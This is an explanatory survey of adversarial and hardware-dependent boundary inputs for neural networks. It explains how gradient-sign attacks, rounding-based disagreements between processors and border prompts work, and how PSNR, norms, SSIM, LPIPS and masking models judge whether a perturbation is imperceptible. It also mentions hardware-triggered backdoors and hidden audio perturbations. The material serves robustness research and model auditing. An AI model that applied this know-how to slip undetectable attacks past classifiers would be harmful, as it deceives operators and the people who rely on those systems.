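# Imperceptible adversarial and boundary inputs: how small a perturbation can be, and what a tighter limit costs to search

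## Adversarial inputs, boundary inputs and imperceptibility

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model that someone has perturbed, within a stated limit, so that the model gives a wrong answer. In the standard case, the model is a neural network that names the object in a photograph, and the perturbation is so slight that the altered photograph looks identical to the natural image it was made from, called the host input. A boundary input, which is rarer, sits so close to the point where the model's answer switches from one class to another that tiny differences in arithmetic can make the same model give different answers on different processors.

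*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) first reported adversarial examples. Changes averaging less than two grey levels (steps on the 0-to-255 scale of an image file) made AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, label randomly chosen photographs as ostriches. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) replaced the slow search for such changes with a single step. The best-known image made this way, reprinted in the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), shows a panda that a network classifies as a gibbon. *Forensicability of Deep Neural Network Inference Pipelines* (Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme, 2021) introduced boundary inputs for telling processors apart.

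### From pixels to a label

An image reaches a classifier as a list of numbers. A grey picture of 28 by 28 pixels, the format of the clothing images in the FMNIST collection, is a list of 784 numbers. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, as in the CIFAR-10 collection, is a list of 3,072, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The network multiplies and adds these numbers through many layers and ends with one score per class, the logit z. The softmax function then turns the logits into confidences that lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1:

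p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The last operation, argmax, keeps only the label, which is the name of the class with the highest confidence. Confidences of 0.96 and 0.51 in "shirt" therefore produce the same output. Schlögl and colleagues observed in their forensic study that small numerical differences between computers appear in the confidences but usually disappear at this step.

Each possible image can be represented as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value. The decision boundary is the set of points where the two leading classes tie, so the confidence gap, which is the highest confidence minus the second highest, is zero there. The tied classes need not each have a confidence of 0.5. In one FMNIST boundary input from the forensic study, the two leading classes are at about 0.318 each, and the other eight classes share the rest.

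Anyone who wants to move an image across the boundary has to know which way to push it, and a gradient supplies the direction. Let J(θ, x, y) be the cost, a number that grows as the model with parameters θ does worse on input x with correct label y. Training lowers J by adjusting θ. A searcher leaves θ alone and computes how J changes with x instead. The result, the gradient with respect to the input, holds one number per pixel value. Its sign tells the searcher whether to raise or lower that value in order to hurt the model, and its size tells how much a small change there matters. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues uses only the signs and shifts every pixel value by the same small amount ε:

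x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Their explanation of why such a small shift can have such a large effect starts from a linear model. Suppose the difference between two logits is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average magnitude m. If every pixel value moves by ε in the direction that increases the difference, the difference grows by ε·m·n. With 100,000 pixel values, an average weight magnitude of 0.01 and a shift of one grey level (1/255 on a scale from 0 to 1), it grows by about 3.9, which multiplies the ratio of the two confidences by about 50. If the shifts have random signs instead, most of the contributions cancel. For weights of equal magnitude, the difference then typically moves by only about 0.012, which changes the ratio by roughly 1%.

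Random noise is therefore a poor substitute for a gradient, as Szegedy and colleagues found on handwritten digits. When they added enough noise to make the digits hardly readable, 51 per cent were still classified correctly. Perturbations about one sixteenth as strong, computed for a particular network, made that network misclassify every digit.

The arithmetic above shows how many tiny shifts can add up, but deep networks are not linear, and it does not fully explain what happens inside them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test of the linear explanation. If the explanation held, an image and its adversarial counterpart would lie in one region where the network behaves linearly. Instead, they lay in different regions, and the network was markedly less linear along the adversarial direction than along random ones.

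### Beyond the boundary or inside a thin strip

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines an adversarial example in the usual way, as a natural-looking input x̃, made from a real input x by a small, well-crafted perturbation, for which the network's output is wrong. The perturbation is small if some measure of the distance between x and x̃ stays under a set limit. Any point within that limit on the wrong side of the decision boundary is a solution, however far past the boundary it lies.

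Going far past the boundary is often an advantage. In *iNNformant*, their follow-up on how inconspicuous boundary inputs can be, Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme (2021) describe adversarial searches as pushing as far past the boundary as the budget allows, so that the result also works on other models, whose boundaries lie elsewhere. This transfer was one of the surprises in the first report on adversarial inputs, by Szegedy and colleagues. A second network, with a different number of units, misclassified 20.3 per cent of the digits they had perturbed against one small network, but made no errors on digits with stronger random noise. A single gradient step can also move an input far past the boundary. Goodfellow and colleagues used this method to make one network misclassify 89.4 per cent of their altered handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent.

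Boundary inputs exist because computers round. Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, illustrate this with three numbers, 100.4, 0.4 and 0.5, and a machine that rounds to a whole number after every addition. Adding from the left gives 100.8, which rounds to 101, and then 101.5, which rounds to 102. Adding from the right gives 0.9, which rounds to 1, and then 101.4, which rounds to 101. Real processors round at around the seventh significant digit in the common 32-bit format, and they differ in the order in which they add. As Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, put it, one trained model is in practice a family of very similar functions, one for each device. If F(x; h) is the label that the model gives to x on hardware h, a boundary input for two devices satisfies

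F(x; h₁) ≠ F(x; h₂)

The two devices have very slightly different decision boundaries, and the solutions lie in the thin strip between them. In one example from *iNNformant*, the local computer recognised the original image as a shirt with 95.59 per cent confidence. After perturbation, an AMD Rome processor classified the image as a shirt with 50.00011 per cent confidence, and an Intel Sandy Bridge processor classified it as a coat with 49.99996 per cent.

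The two definitions also differ in what counts as success. An adversarial example has to produce a wrong answer, while a boundary input only has to produce different answers on different machines. One of those answers may well be right, as it was for the shirt, so the same image can be an adversarial example on one machine and correctly classified on another.

An adversarial search that minimises the perturbation stops just past the boundary, but evidently not close enough to it to produce boundary inputs reliably. Möller, Pirch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*, tested whether such searches find inputs that cause disagreement between the software libraries that carry out a network's matrix arithmetic. They called these inputs Chimera examples. Minimal adversarial examples caused disagreement in 0 per cent of cases on FMNIST, in 0 per cent on CIFAR-10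 when both libraries ran on ordinary processors, and in 1.76 per cent when one of them ran on a graphics processor. A search designed to find Chimera examples reached 19, 14 and 95 per cent respectively. The inputs also had to consist of whole-number pixel values, so rounding may account for some of the failures.

Boundary inputs also transfer between models less readily than adversarial examples. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) studied the equivalent for language models, which they call border inputs. These are prompts after which two tokens (words or pieces of words) tie as the most likely continuation. The odds that a prompt was a border input on one commercial service were 2.4 times as high if it was also one on another service running the same model. For services running different models the factor was 1.07, which is almost no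 relation.

Two machines can disagree on an input that nobody crafted. *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026) compares small language models on a Mac and on an RB3, an embedded board, using the same model files and 1,999 ordinary questions. Between the two machines, Qwen2.5 1.5B changed its answer on 56 questions and LFM2 on 224. Each machine was consistent with itself, and the disagreement persisted when both received the same token IDs. A search can also produce a disagreement on an input the searcher chooses, with little visible change to that input.

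### Four meanings of "imperceptible"

Papers on adversarial and boundary inputs use "imperceptible" and related words for at least four properties, and an input can have any one of them without the others.

The easiest property to check is whether a perturbation is small under a formula, such as the largest change to any single pixel value or the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a figure in decibels that rises as the average squared change falls. Whether a person can see the perturbation depends on the observer, the screen and the viewing distance, so a formula alone cannot determine it. An input is storable if an ordinary image file can hold it, which for 8-bit images means that every pixel value is a whole number from 0 to 255. Lastly, an input may be undetectable by a program, which can examine pixel values and confidences that no human viewer would notice.

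The perturbations in the best boundary inputs in *iNNformant* are small and invisible, but an ordinary image file cannot store them. Schlögl and colleagues assembled a set of clothing images that can identify any of four processor types, each with a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of at least 70.93 decibels. That figure corresponds to a typical change of about 0.07 of a grey level per pixel. Spread evenly over the picture, such a change is far too faint for an ordinary 8-bit screen to display or a person to see. Saving the picture in an ordinary file also erases it, because every value is rounded to the nearest whole number and any change of less than half a grey level is lost. Schlögl and colleagues acknowledge that surviving 8-bit rounding conflicts with achieving a high PSNR. They also do not claim that their inputs are undetectable, because anyone able to run the model on several processors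 can see that the labels differ.

Storability is a stricter condition than staying within the valid pixel range. Many attacks clip their results to keep every pixel value between 0 and 255, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes, but a clipped value such as 117.3 still cannot be stored in an 8-bit file. Zhang and colleagues therefore round their border images to whole numbers so that they can save them as PNG files, and Möller and colleagues include storability in their definition of a Chimera example.

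A perturbation can also stay within its budget and be plainly visible. Goodfellow and colleagues reported their 89.4 per cent error rate on handwritten digits with a budget of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 64 grey levels per pixel. They defended this budget on the ground that the images are essentially ink or no ink, and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. Claiming that the digits remain readable is weaker than claiming that nobody notices the change. A larger budget (ε) makes misclassification more likely but also makes the perturbation easier for a human to spot, according to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), the manual of a widely used attack toolkit.

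### Who searches, and with what access

Attackers want a wrong answer that nobody notices in time. Boundary inputs also help them when a company develops a model on one kind of machine and deploys it on another, because an input can appear harmless during development and cause a wrong answer after deployment. People who test robustness run the same searches to learn how small a perturbation can make their own model fail, and sometimes use the results in training. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on adversarial inputs, its error rate on such inputs fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent, though it still assigned high confidence to its wrong answers.

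Auditors are the least familiar of the three groups, and boundary inputs suit them best. Zhang and colleagues point out that a customer who pays for a model on an expensive Nvidia H100 cannot verify that the provider uses one. The provider may also have swapped the model itself. Chauvin and colleagues used border inputs to monitor 53 commercial language-model services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight of them. One of these changes matched an entry in a provider's public change log.

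Auditors have their own reason to want inconspicuous inputs. In the scenario behind *iNNformant*, a model's owner wants to know whether a licensee runs it only on licensed hardware. If the test images look odd, the licensee can send them to the licensed machine and everything else to a cheaper one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same evasion with language models by avoiding query patterns that a provider could recognise. The method compares the remote model's behaviour with that of an authentic local copy, so concealment depends on the queries looking ordinary and not on the size of a perturbation.

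A searcher's options depend on their access to the model. In a white-box search, the searcher has the model and can compute its gradients. In a label-only search, the searcher sees only the class returned for each input, with no confidence gap to show whether the last change moved the input closer to the boundary. Some services fall between the two and also return confidences or their logarithms. The literature uses "black-box" for both label-only and this intermediate access, so results under that name are not always comparable. Zhang and colleagues apply the term to a service that returns output probabilities, while Chauvin and colleagues apply it to one that returns only output tokens.

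White-box access to the model is not quite enough to find boundary inputs. The search in *iNNformant* also needs predictions and gradients from every processor it is meant to distinguish. Gradients guide the search towards the boundary but not into the strip itself, because the rounding differences that create the strip do not vary smoothly with the input. Using a finished boundary input requires much less access, because the auditor computes it on their own machines and then only has to send it to the provider and read the label.

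## Measuring a perturbation with PSNR and pixel norms

The perturbation δ of an image is a list of n numbers, one for each pixel value. Papers on adversarial and boundary inputs usually summarize this list as a single number, either the PSNR or one of two norms. All three are computed from the same differences, but the two norms depend differently on how the change is spread across the pixels. The PSNR and the L2 norm are the same measure on different scales.

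### From squared differences to decibels

The mean squared error is the average of the squared changes:

MSE = (1/n) · Σ_i δ_i²

Squaring stops increases and decreases from cancelling out. It also gives large changes much more weight, so that one change of 10 grey levels counts as much as a hundred changes of 1. The square root of the MSE, the root-mean-square (RMS) change, is again in grey levels and is the easiest of these quantities to picture. PSNR compares it with MAX, the width of the scale on which pixel values lie:

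PSNR = 10 log₁₀(MAX² / MSE) = 20 log₁₀(MAX / RMS)

MAX is 255 for 8-bit images, or 1 if the pixel values run from 0 to 1. It depends on the file format, not the picture's brightness, so the same perturbation has the same PSNR on a night scene and on a snowfield. *Wavelet Based Image Coding Schemes* (Rehna and Jeya Kumar, 2012) reports an MSE of 7.21 for a compressed copy of "Lena", a portrait long used as a test image in compression research. Dividing 255² by 7.21 gives about 9,019, whose base-10 logarithm is 3.955, so the PSNR is 39.55 dB. The RMS change is about 2.7 grey levels.

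Because the scale is logarithmic, every additional 6.02 dB halves the RMS change, and every 20 dB divides it by ten. An RMS change of 2.55 grey levels gives 40 dB, and one about 32 times smaller, 0.08, gives 70 dB. Two identical images have an MSE of zero and an infinite PSNR.

Small differences in convention can shift a published PSNR by several decibels. Dividing the sum of squared changes in a colour picture by the number of pixels instead of the number of pixel values lowers the result by 4.8 dB. Some networks take pixel values from −1 to 1, a range of width 2, and leaving MAX at 1 then lowers the PSNR by another 6 dB.

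Average PSNRs over many images can also mislead, because there are two ways to compute them. *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* (2026), a study of tracing generated images to their source, averages the MSE first and converts the result to decibels. Other papers may average the decibels. For example, two images with MSEs of 1 and 100 have PSNRs of 48.1 and 28.1 dB, which average 38.1 dB, but their average MSE of 50.5 corresponds to 31.1 dB. Averaging the MSE first never gives the higher figure, because images with large errors dominate the average.

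### The two norms and their conversions

The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, that is, the straight-line distance between the two images. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value:

‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ_i δ_i²)  and  ‖δ‖∞ = max_i |δ_i|

The sum under the root is n times the MSE, so the L2 norm is √n times the RMS change. With pixel values from 0 to 1, it follows that

PSNR = 20 log₁₀(√n / ‖δ‖₂)

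*Almost for Free* (Warnecke and Rieck, 2026), which uses simple image filters to fool image classifiers, expresses PSNR directly in terms of the L2 norm. For an image of known size, either figure determines the other. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), an evaluation of attacks on medical imaging models, lists PSNR and L2 among five "complementary" metrics, but for any one image the two give the same information.

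The L∞ norm only narrows PSNR down to a range. The RMS change is largest when every pixel value moves by the full amount and smallest when only one of them does, so

20 log₁₀(1 / ‖δ‖∞) ≤ PSNR ≤ 20 log₁₀(1 / ‖δ‖∞) + 10 log₁₀ n

The PSNR range is 35 dB wide for a 32×32 colour image and 52 dB wide for a 224×224 one. A perturbation from the fast gradient sign method is at or near the bottom of the range, because it changes every pixel value by ε except where clipping limits the change. Random changes distributed uniformly between −ε and ε give a PSNR about 4.8 dB higher.

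An L∞ budget therefore guarantees a minimum PSNR. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) attacks the confidence of models that answer questions about pictures. It tries budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 grey levels, which guarantee at least 42.1, 36.1, 30.1 and 24.0 dB respectively. Its main results use 8 grey levels, which it calls small but "not strictly imperceptible". The budget of 0.25 that Goodfellow and colleagues used on handwritten digits guarantees only 12.0 dB.

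The table gives the conversions for two sizes of colour image, with L2 norms on the 0-to-1 scale.

| Perturbation | RMS change (grey levels) | L2 norm, 32×32 (n = 3,072) | L2 norm, 224×224 (n = 150,528) | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel value changes by 8 | 8 | 1.74 | 12.2 | 30.1 |
| Every pixel value changes by 4 | 4 | 0.87 | 6.09 | 36.1 |
| PSNR set to 40 dB | 2.55 | 0.55 | 3.88 | 40.0 |
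| L2 norm of 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image | 2.30 | 0.50 | 3.50 | 40.9 |
| Every pixel value changes by 2 | 2 | 0.43 | 3.04 | 42.1 |
| L2 norm of 3 on a 224×224 image | 1.97 | 0.43 | 3.00 | 42.2 |
| Every pixel value changes by 1 | 1 | 0.22 | 1.52 | 48.1 |
| PSNR set to 50 dB | 0.81 | 0.18 | 1.23 | 50.0 |
| PSNR set to 70 dB | 0.08 | 0.018 | 0.12 | 70.0 |

The RMS column gives an average, so it doesn't limit how much any one pixel value can change. An L2 budget of 0.5 lets a single pixel value move by 127 grey levels if the others don't change, and a budget of 3 lets three whole pixels go from black to white. In 8-bit images, a whole-number perturbation that leaves most pixel values unchanged can exceed 48.1 dB, which people sometimes assume is the ceiling.

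### Why a large image leaves more room

Suppose a searcher has to keep the PSNR at or above some minimum τ. Solving the conversion for the L2 norm gives the longest perturbation allowed:

‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n · 10^(−τ/20)

*We Can Hide More Bits* (Petrov, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) uses this relation to work out how much hidden data a picture can carry. At a fixed PSNR, the allowed images fill a ball around the host image whose radius grows with √n. A 224×224 picture has 49 times as many pixel values as a 32×32 one, so its ball has seven times the radius, which at 40 dB is 3.88 instead of 0.55. The RMS change is the same in both pictures, and the larger radius comes entirely from having more values to change. The larger radius helps a searcher reach the decision boundary if the distance from the host image to the boundary grows more slowly than the radius.

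The number of different pictures inside the ball grows much faster than the ball's radius. For a uniformly grey host image, the volume formula that Petrov and colleagues use gives at most about 3.4 bits per pixel value at 40 dB. That is about 10,000 bits for a 32×32 colour image and 510,000 for a 224×224 one, and each extra bit doubles the number of pictures. As long as the formula holds, tightening the limit by 6 dB removes one bit per pixel value. These figures count every picture the limit permits, and do not show how many of them change the model's answer or where to find those that do.

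A perturbation spread over more pixel values can achieve the same effect at a higher PSNR, because many tiny shifts add up. If k equally important pixel values have to change by T in total, each one moves by T/k, and the squares add up to T²/k. Spreading the same total over a hundred times as many values therefore cuts the MSE to a hundredth and raises the PSNR by 20 dB. Schlögl and colleagues chose a variant of the fast gradient sign method for their boundary inputs because they expected many small changes to give a higher PSNR than a few large ones, but they did not make PSNR an objective of the search.

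Schlögl and colleagues found that successful boundary inputs had a mean PSNR of 52.1 dB on FMNIST and 60.8 dB on CIFAR-10, whose images have almost four times as many pixel values. They suggest the larger input as a possible reason for the gap but say that they cannot explain it causally. If the perturbations had the same L2 length in both collections, the difference in the number of pixel values alone would add 5.9 dB, about two thirds of the gap. But the pictures and the networks differ too, and the search succeeded on 70.5 per cent of the FMNIST images and only 28.25 per cent of the CIFAR-10 ones, so the two means come from differently selected sets of images. The paper's CIFAR-10 median of 85.76 dB must be a misprint, because it exceeds the printed maximum of 81.48 dB.

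### Equal PSNR, different pictures

A 224×224 colour photograph has 150,528 pixel values. Changing each by one grey level gives a sum of squared changes of 150,528 × 1². Adding 224 grey levels to the red, green and blue values of only a single black pixel gives 3 × 224², which is the same number. Both perturbations have an MSE of exactly 1, an L2 norm of 1.52 (with pixel values scaled to 0–1) and a PSNR of 48.1 dB.

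One perturbation changes every pixel by one grey level, and the other adds a pale dot to a dark background. Unlike PSNR, the L∞ norm distinguishes them, at 1 grey level against 224, which is one reason to report it alongside PSNR.

The dot's PSNR also depends on how much untouched picture surrounds it. In a 32×32 image, the same dot produces the same MSE as changing every pixel value by 7 grey levels, and the PSNR drops to 31.2 dB. Adding a wide border to both the host image and the altered one would raise the PSNR again without making the dot any fainter. Even a limit of 70 dB permits a single pixel in a 224×224 image to be 18 grey levels too bright in all three colours.

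PSNR and the L∞ norm together still do not determine how visible a perturbation is, because neither takes account of pattern. If a picture's values are all well clear of 0 and 255, adding 8 grey levels to every pixel makes it slightly brighter. Adding or subtracting 8 at random for each pixel gives it a fine grain. Adding 8 to the left half and subtracting 8 from the right creates a step of 16 grey levels down the middle. All three versions have a PSNR of 30.1 dB and an L∞ norm of 8. Shuffling the changes among the pixels or flipping their signs alters neither figure. Neither formula takes account of the original image either, so the same noise gets the same scores on a clear sky as on gravel.

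*Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) compares attacks under several norms and finds that those with L2 and L∞ limits produce square patches of noise, while those that limit the number of altered pixels leave the rest of the image unchanged. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), four attacks had the same L∞ budget of 16 grey levels, yet viewers picked out images from one attack 84 per cent of the time and images from two others only about 30 per cent of the time.

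Compression engineers had already found that PSNR can fall only slightly even when people notice the distortion. Welstead's 1999 textbook, *Fractal and Wavelet Image Compression Techniques*, shows a compressed photograph of a rose at 24.9 dB with square blocks across it. He observes that the blocks are quite noticeable to people but do little to lower the PSNR. He suggests that a measure that also compared gradients, the differences between neighbouring pixels, might suit such cases better.

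### Where the 40–50 dB rule comes from

Schlögl and colleagues judge their boundary inputs against a PSNR range of 40–50 dB, which they say is accepted as imperceptible in the literature on lossy image compression. Lossy compression shrinks a file by discarding part of the picture, and its designers need a quick measure of the damage at each file size. PSNR works reasonably well for this when two methods compress the same picture and leave similar kinds of error, but it doesn't measure whether anyone can see the difference.

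Schlögl and colleagues cite Welstead's book as their source for high-quality compression, but it offers little support for a threshold. Its chapter comparing compression methods plots results for "Lena" on a scale from 21 to 39 dB, which ends below the supposed range. Welstead names no PSNR there at which damage becomes invisible, and warns that PSNR is "not always a good measure of perceived image quality". Elsewhere he describes a method whose pictures look acceptable at about 21 dB because their errors do not form blocks.

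Rehna and Jeya Kumar explicitly state the rule that people can hardly tell two images apart at 40 dB or more, but they attribute it only to what "is said" and report no experiment with viewers. In their survey's example, they could barely distinguish a compressed "Lena" at 40.32 dB from the original, even under very close examination. They also describe a version at 30.85 dB as "almost indistinguishable", with some blurring at the top of the hat. On this evidence, 40 dB is comfortably high enough to make changes hard to see in one portrait, under one family of compression methods.

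Later papers have extended the convention in different ways. *k-Modulus Method for Image Transformation* (2013) notes that lossy compression typically gives 30 to 50 dB and treats that range as a standard of quality, concluding that its own results, some as low as 32.3 dB, are "quite acceptable". *Effect of Embedding Watermark on Compression of the Digital Images* (2010) treats anything above 40 dB as good, but then repeats an older warning that PSNR values are meaningful only when compared with each other.

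Research on hidden data and adversarial inputs has adopted PSNR without agreeing on a threshold for imperceptibility. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of adversarial attacks, lists PSNR first among the measures of imperceptibility. Petrov and colleagues call a watermark with a PSNR above 40 dB "relatively imperceptible". Warnecke and Rieck call their changes "hardly noticeable" because they stay above 20 dB. That limit allows an RMS change of 25.5 grey levels, ten times what 40 dB allows.

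A threshold from compression may also not carry over to adversarial perturbations. Compression errors arise when software simplifies edges and textures, so they tend to lie in the busy parts of a picture. An adversarial perturbation follows the gradient of a network, and nothing in the search keeps it out of smooth areas such as a cheek or an empty sky. A compressed image and an attacked image, both at 42 dB, may therefore have little in common beyond their average squared change.

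In *Perceptually Lossless Image Compression*, Hahn and Mathews aim for compression with no visible loss at a specified viewing distance. They calculate a separate limit on the error at each location in the image rather than relying on a PSNR threshold.

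## What people can see

Vision researchers and image engineers have built measures that, unlike PSNR and the pixel norms, depend on the original image as well as the perturbation. Some compare local patterns or colours, others estimate how large a change the eye would miss at each point, and the most recent compare the internal responses of a neural network. All of them predict what people can see, and experiments with people contradict many of these predictions.

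### Structure and colour

The structural similarity index (SSIM), which Wang, Bovik and colleagues published in 2004, compares two images window by window. For each pair of matching windows x and y it uses the mean brightness μ, the variance σ² and the covariance σ_xy, which is high when both windows brighten and darken in the same places:

SSIM(x, y) = [(2μ_x μ_y + C₁)(2σ_xy + C₂)] / [(μ_x² + μ_y² + C₁)(σ_x² + σ_y² + C₂)]

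The constants C₁ and C₂ keep the ratio stable in dark or flat windows. Their usual values for 8-bit images are about 6.5 and 58.5. Identical windows score 1, and the SSIM of a picture is the average score of all its windows.

SSIM can distinguish perturbations that have the same PSNR. Adding 8 grey levels to every pixel of a window with a mean of 100 gives an SSIM of 0.997. Randomly adding or subtracting 8 at each pixel gives about 0.48 if the window was uniform, but about 0.98 if its values already had a standard deviation of 40. The PSNR is 30.1 dB in all three cases. SSIM therefore roughly reflects how busy texture hides noise.

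SSIM, a measure of how similar two images are, can give a low score to images that look alike if one has been shifted slightly. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, discuss a small picture of a horse that a network classified as a truck after a slight geometric shift. The two versions look alike to a person, but their SSIM is only 0.36. SSIM can also give a high score to images that look clearly different. Swapping one actor's face for another's left a portrait with an SSIM of 0.95, while adding uniform noise to the original portrait gave 0.87. Because SSIM is averaged over the whole picture, a drastic change to a small area lowers the score only slightly.

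In its usual form SSIM also works on brightness alone. CIEDE2000, the standard formula for the difference between two colours, splits that difference into lightness (ΔL′), strength of colour (ΔC′) and hue (ΔH′):

ΔE₀₀ = √[(ΔL′/S_L)² + (ΔC′/S_C)² + (ΔH′/S_H)² + R_T (ΔC′/S_C)(ΔH′/S_H)]

The divisors S correct for the eye's uneven sensitivity. For instance, people tolerate a larger change in a vivid red than in a grey, so S_C grows with the strength of the colour. The R_T term corrects a remaining error among blues. A common rule of thumb is that a difference of about 1 is barely visible, but this applies to two uniform patches side by side. Computed pixel by pixel, CIEDE2000 doesn't account for pattern, and neither does PSNR. It would give a large difference between the individual dots in a printed magazine photograph and the blended colour that a reader sees at arm's length.

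### Thresholds and masking

A just-noticeable difference is the smallest change that observers detect at a stated rate, such as three quarters of the time, under stated viewing conditions. Models of it give every pixel of the host image its own threshold. In a model that many later ones build on, from *A Perceptually Tuned Subband Image Coder Based on the Measure of Just-Noticeable-Distortion Profile* (1995), Chou and Li set the threshold T for a pixel whose surroundings have average brightness b at

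T(b) = 17 · (1 − √(b/127)) + 3 for b ≤ 127
T(b) = (3/128) · (b − 127) + 3 for b > 127

The visibility threshold is 3 grey levels on mid-grey, 6 on white and 20 on black. A second threshold, for texture masking, rises where neighbouring pixels differ strongly, and the model uses whichever is larger. A change of 2 grey levels is therefore below the threshold everywhere. A change of 8 exceeds it on any flat background brighter than about grey level 63, but can go unseen in foliage.

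In *VIP*, Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025) perturb images to stop vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, from detecting a chosen object. They set no limit on the perturbation's norm in their main experiments. They similarly attribute the perturbation's visibility to local texture, saying it shows most in flat regions.

Threshold models have three weaknesses that matter for adversarial inputs. Their thresholds hold for only one viewing distance, because the eye is most sensitive to patterns that repeat a few times per degree of the visual field and much less sensitive to finer ones. Pixel-by-pixel noise is the finest pattern a screen can show, so stepping back hides it and zooming in makes it visible. Simple models also treat sharp outlines as texture and overestimate how much they conceal. Finally, the eye pools information over an area, so a broad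 pattern can be visible even when every pixel in it is below its own threshold.

A loud tone makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, even some that come just before or after it. MP3 compression uses a model of this effect, called masking, to choose what to discard. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr et al., 2018) used such a model to keep a perturbation below the host recording's masking threshold, the level under which the recording makes it inaudible. Such a perturbation can carry more energy than quiet, uniform noise and still be harder to hear. Playback volume, headphones and room acoustics affect how well it is hidden, because they change which sounds mask others.

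### Learned distances and the scores of common budgets

LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, replaces hand-written rules with a neural network trained to recognise objects. Both images pass through the network, and at several layers l the measure compares the internal responses f at each position (h, w), after scaling them to unit length:

LPIPS(x, y) = Σ_l (1 / H_l W_l) Σ_h,w ‖ w_l ⊙ ( f_l(x)_hw − f_l(y)_hw ) ‖²

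H_l and W_l are the height and width of the layer. The weights w_l come from fitting the score to human judgements of which of two distorted patches is closer to an original. Identical images score 0. DISTS (deep image structure and texture similarity) uses the same kind of responses but compares their averages over the picture, which capture texture, and their correlations, which capture structure. It is designed to tolerate one patch of grass replacing another, which is sensible for judging quality but unhelpful for predicting whether someone comparing the two pictures would see a difference.

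Both measures rely on the kind of network that adversarial perturbations fool. In a passage that Sharif and colleagues quote, Goodfellow and colleagues called adversarial examples disappointing because computer vision had been using distances between network features as a stand-in for perceptual distance. The feature distance may be large for a perturbation that people can't see, or small for a plainly visible one that a search has tuned to leave the features in place.

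In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) studied attacks that limit the sum of all pixel changes, which usually produce a few large ones. When they also capped each change at 32 grey levels or less, the attacks kept a median of 97 per cent of their success, and the largest change fell by a median of 80 per cent. LPIPS and DISTS scores also fell in some ImageNet settings. The researchers interpret this as lower measured distortion, but do not infer that the changes would be less visible to people.

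*RAID* (2025), a dataset of perturbed images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, also does not call its perturbations imperceptible. Measurements in *RAID* and *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* show how the common L∞ budgets score.

| Change to the image | Mean LPIPS | Mean SSIM | Measured in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-lossless JPEG compression | 0.006 | – | *Vision-Language Model Confidence* |
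| Crop of two pixels | 0.074 | – | *Vision-Language Model Confidence* |
| Budget of 8 grey levels | 0.067 | 0.892 | *Vision-Language Model Confidence* |
| Budget of 8 grey levels | 0.09 | 0.85 | *RAID* |
| Budget of 16 grey levels | 0.24 | 0.63 | *RAID* |
| Budget of 32 grey levels | 0.40 | 0.47 | *RAID* |

Perturbations of up to 8 grey levels have an average LPIPS score about eleven times that of near-lossless compression and slightly below that of a two-pixel crop. Hardly anyone would notice such a crop without seeing the original, whereas noise of up to 8 grey levels can show in a plain sky, so nearly equal LPIPS scores don't imply equal visibility. At 8 grey levels, the standard deviation of LPIPS in *RAID* is 0.07, almost as large as the mean. By this measure, a fixed budget distorts some pictures far more than others.

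### Same label, different picture

Sharif and colleagues asked people what each image showed rather than whether two images were similar, because images can resemble each other in many ways, which makes the question of similarity ambiguous. They recruited 399 people in the United States through Prolific, an online platform, and gave each of them 25 images to sort into ten classes. Every image appeared at its original size, twice that size and four times that size.

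Some participants saw untouched images, others saw ordinary adversarial examples, and a third group saw images altered by about as much under the same norm, but designed to mislead people as well as the network. For the digits, a team member made these alterations by hand in a photo editor, changing about 35 of the 784 pixels on average. For the CIFAR-10 photographs, the researchers steered an ordinary gradient search towards patterns with low structural similarity (SSIM).

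| Limit on the perturbation | Untouched images | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% of pixels on average (digits) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 norm of 6 (CIFAR-10) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞ norm of 0.1 (CIFAR-10) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The percentages show the share of correct labels. The middle row is the most informative because every altered image in it has an L2 norm of exactly 6 and therefore the same PSNR, 19.3 dB. The difference between 89 and 57 per cent comes from how the changes are arranged. This difference also supports SSIM, which the researchers used to choose between the two arrangements.

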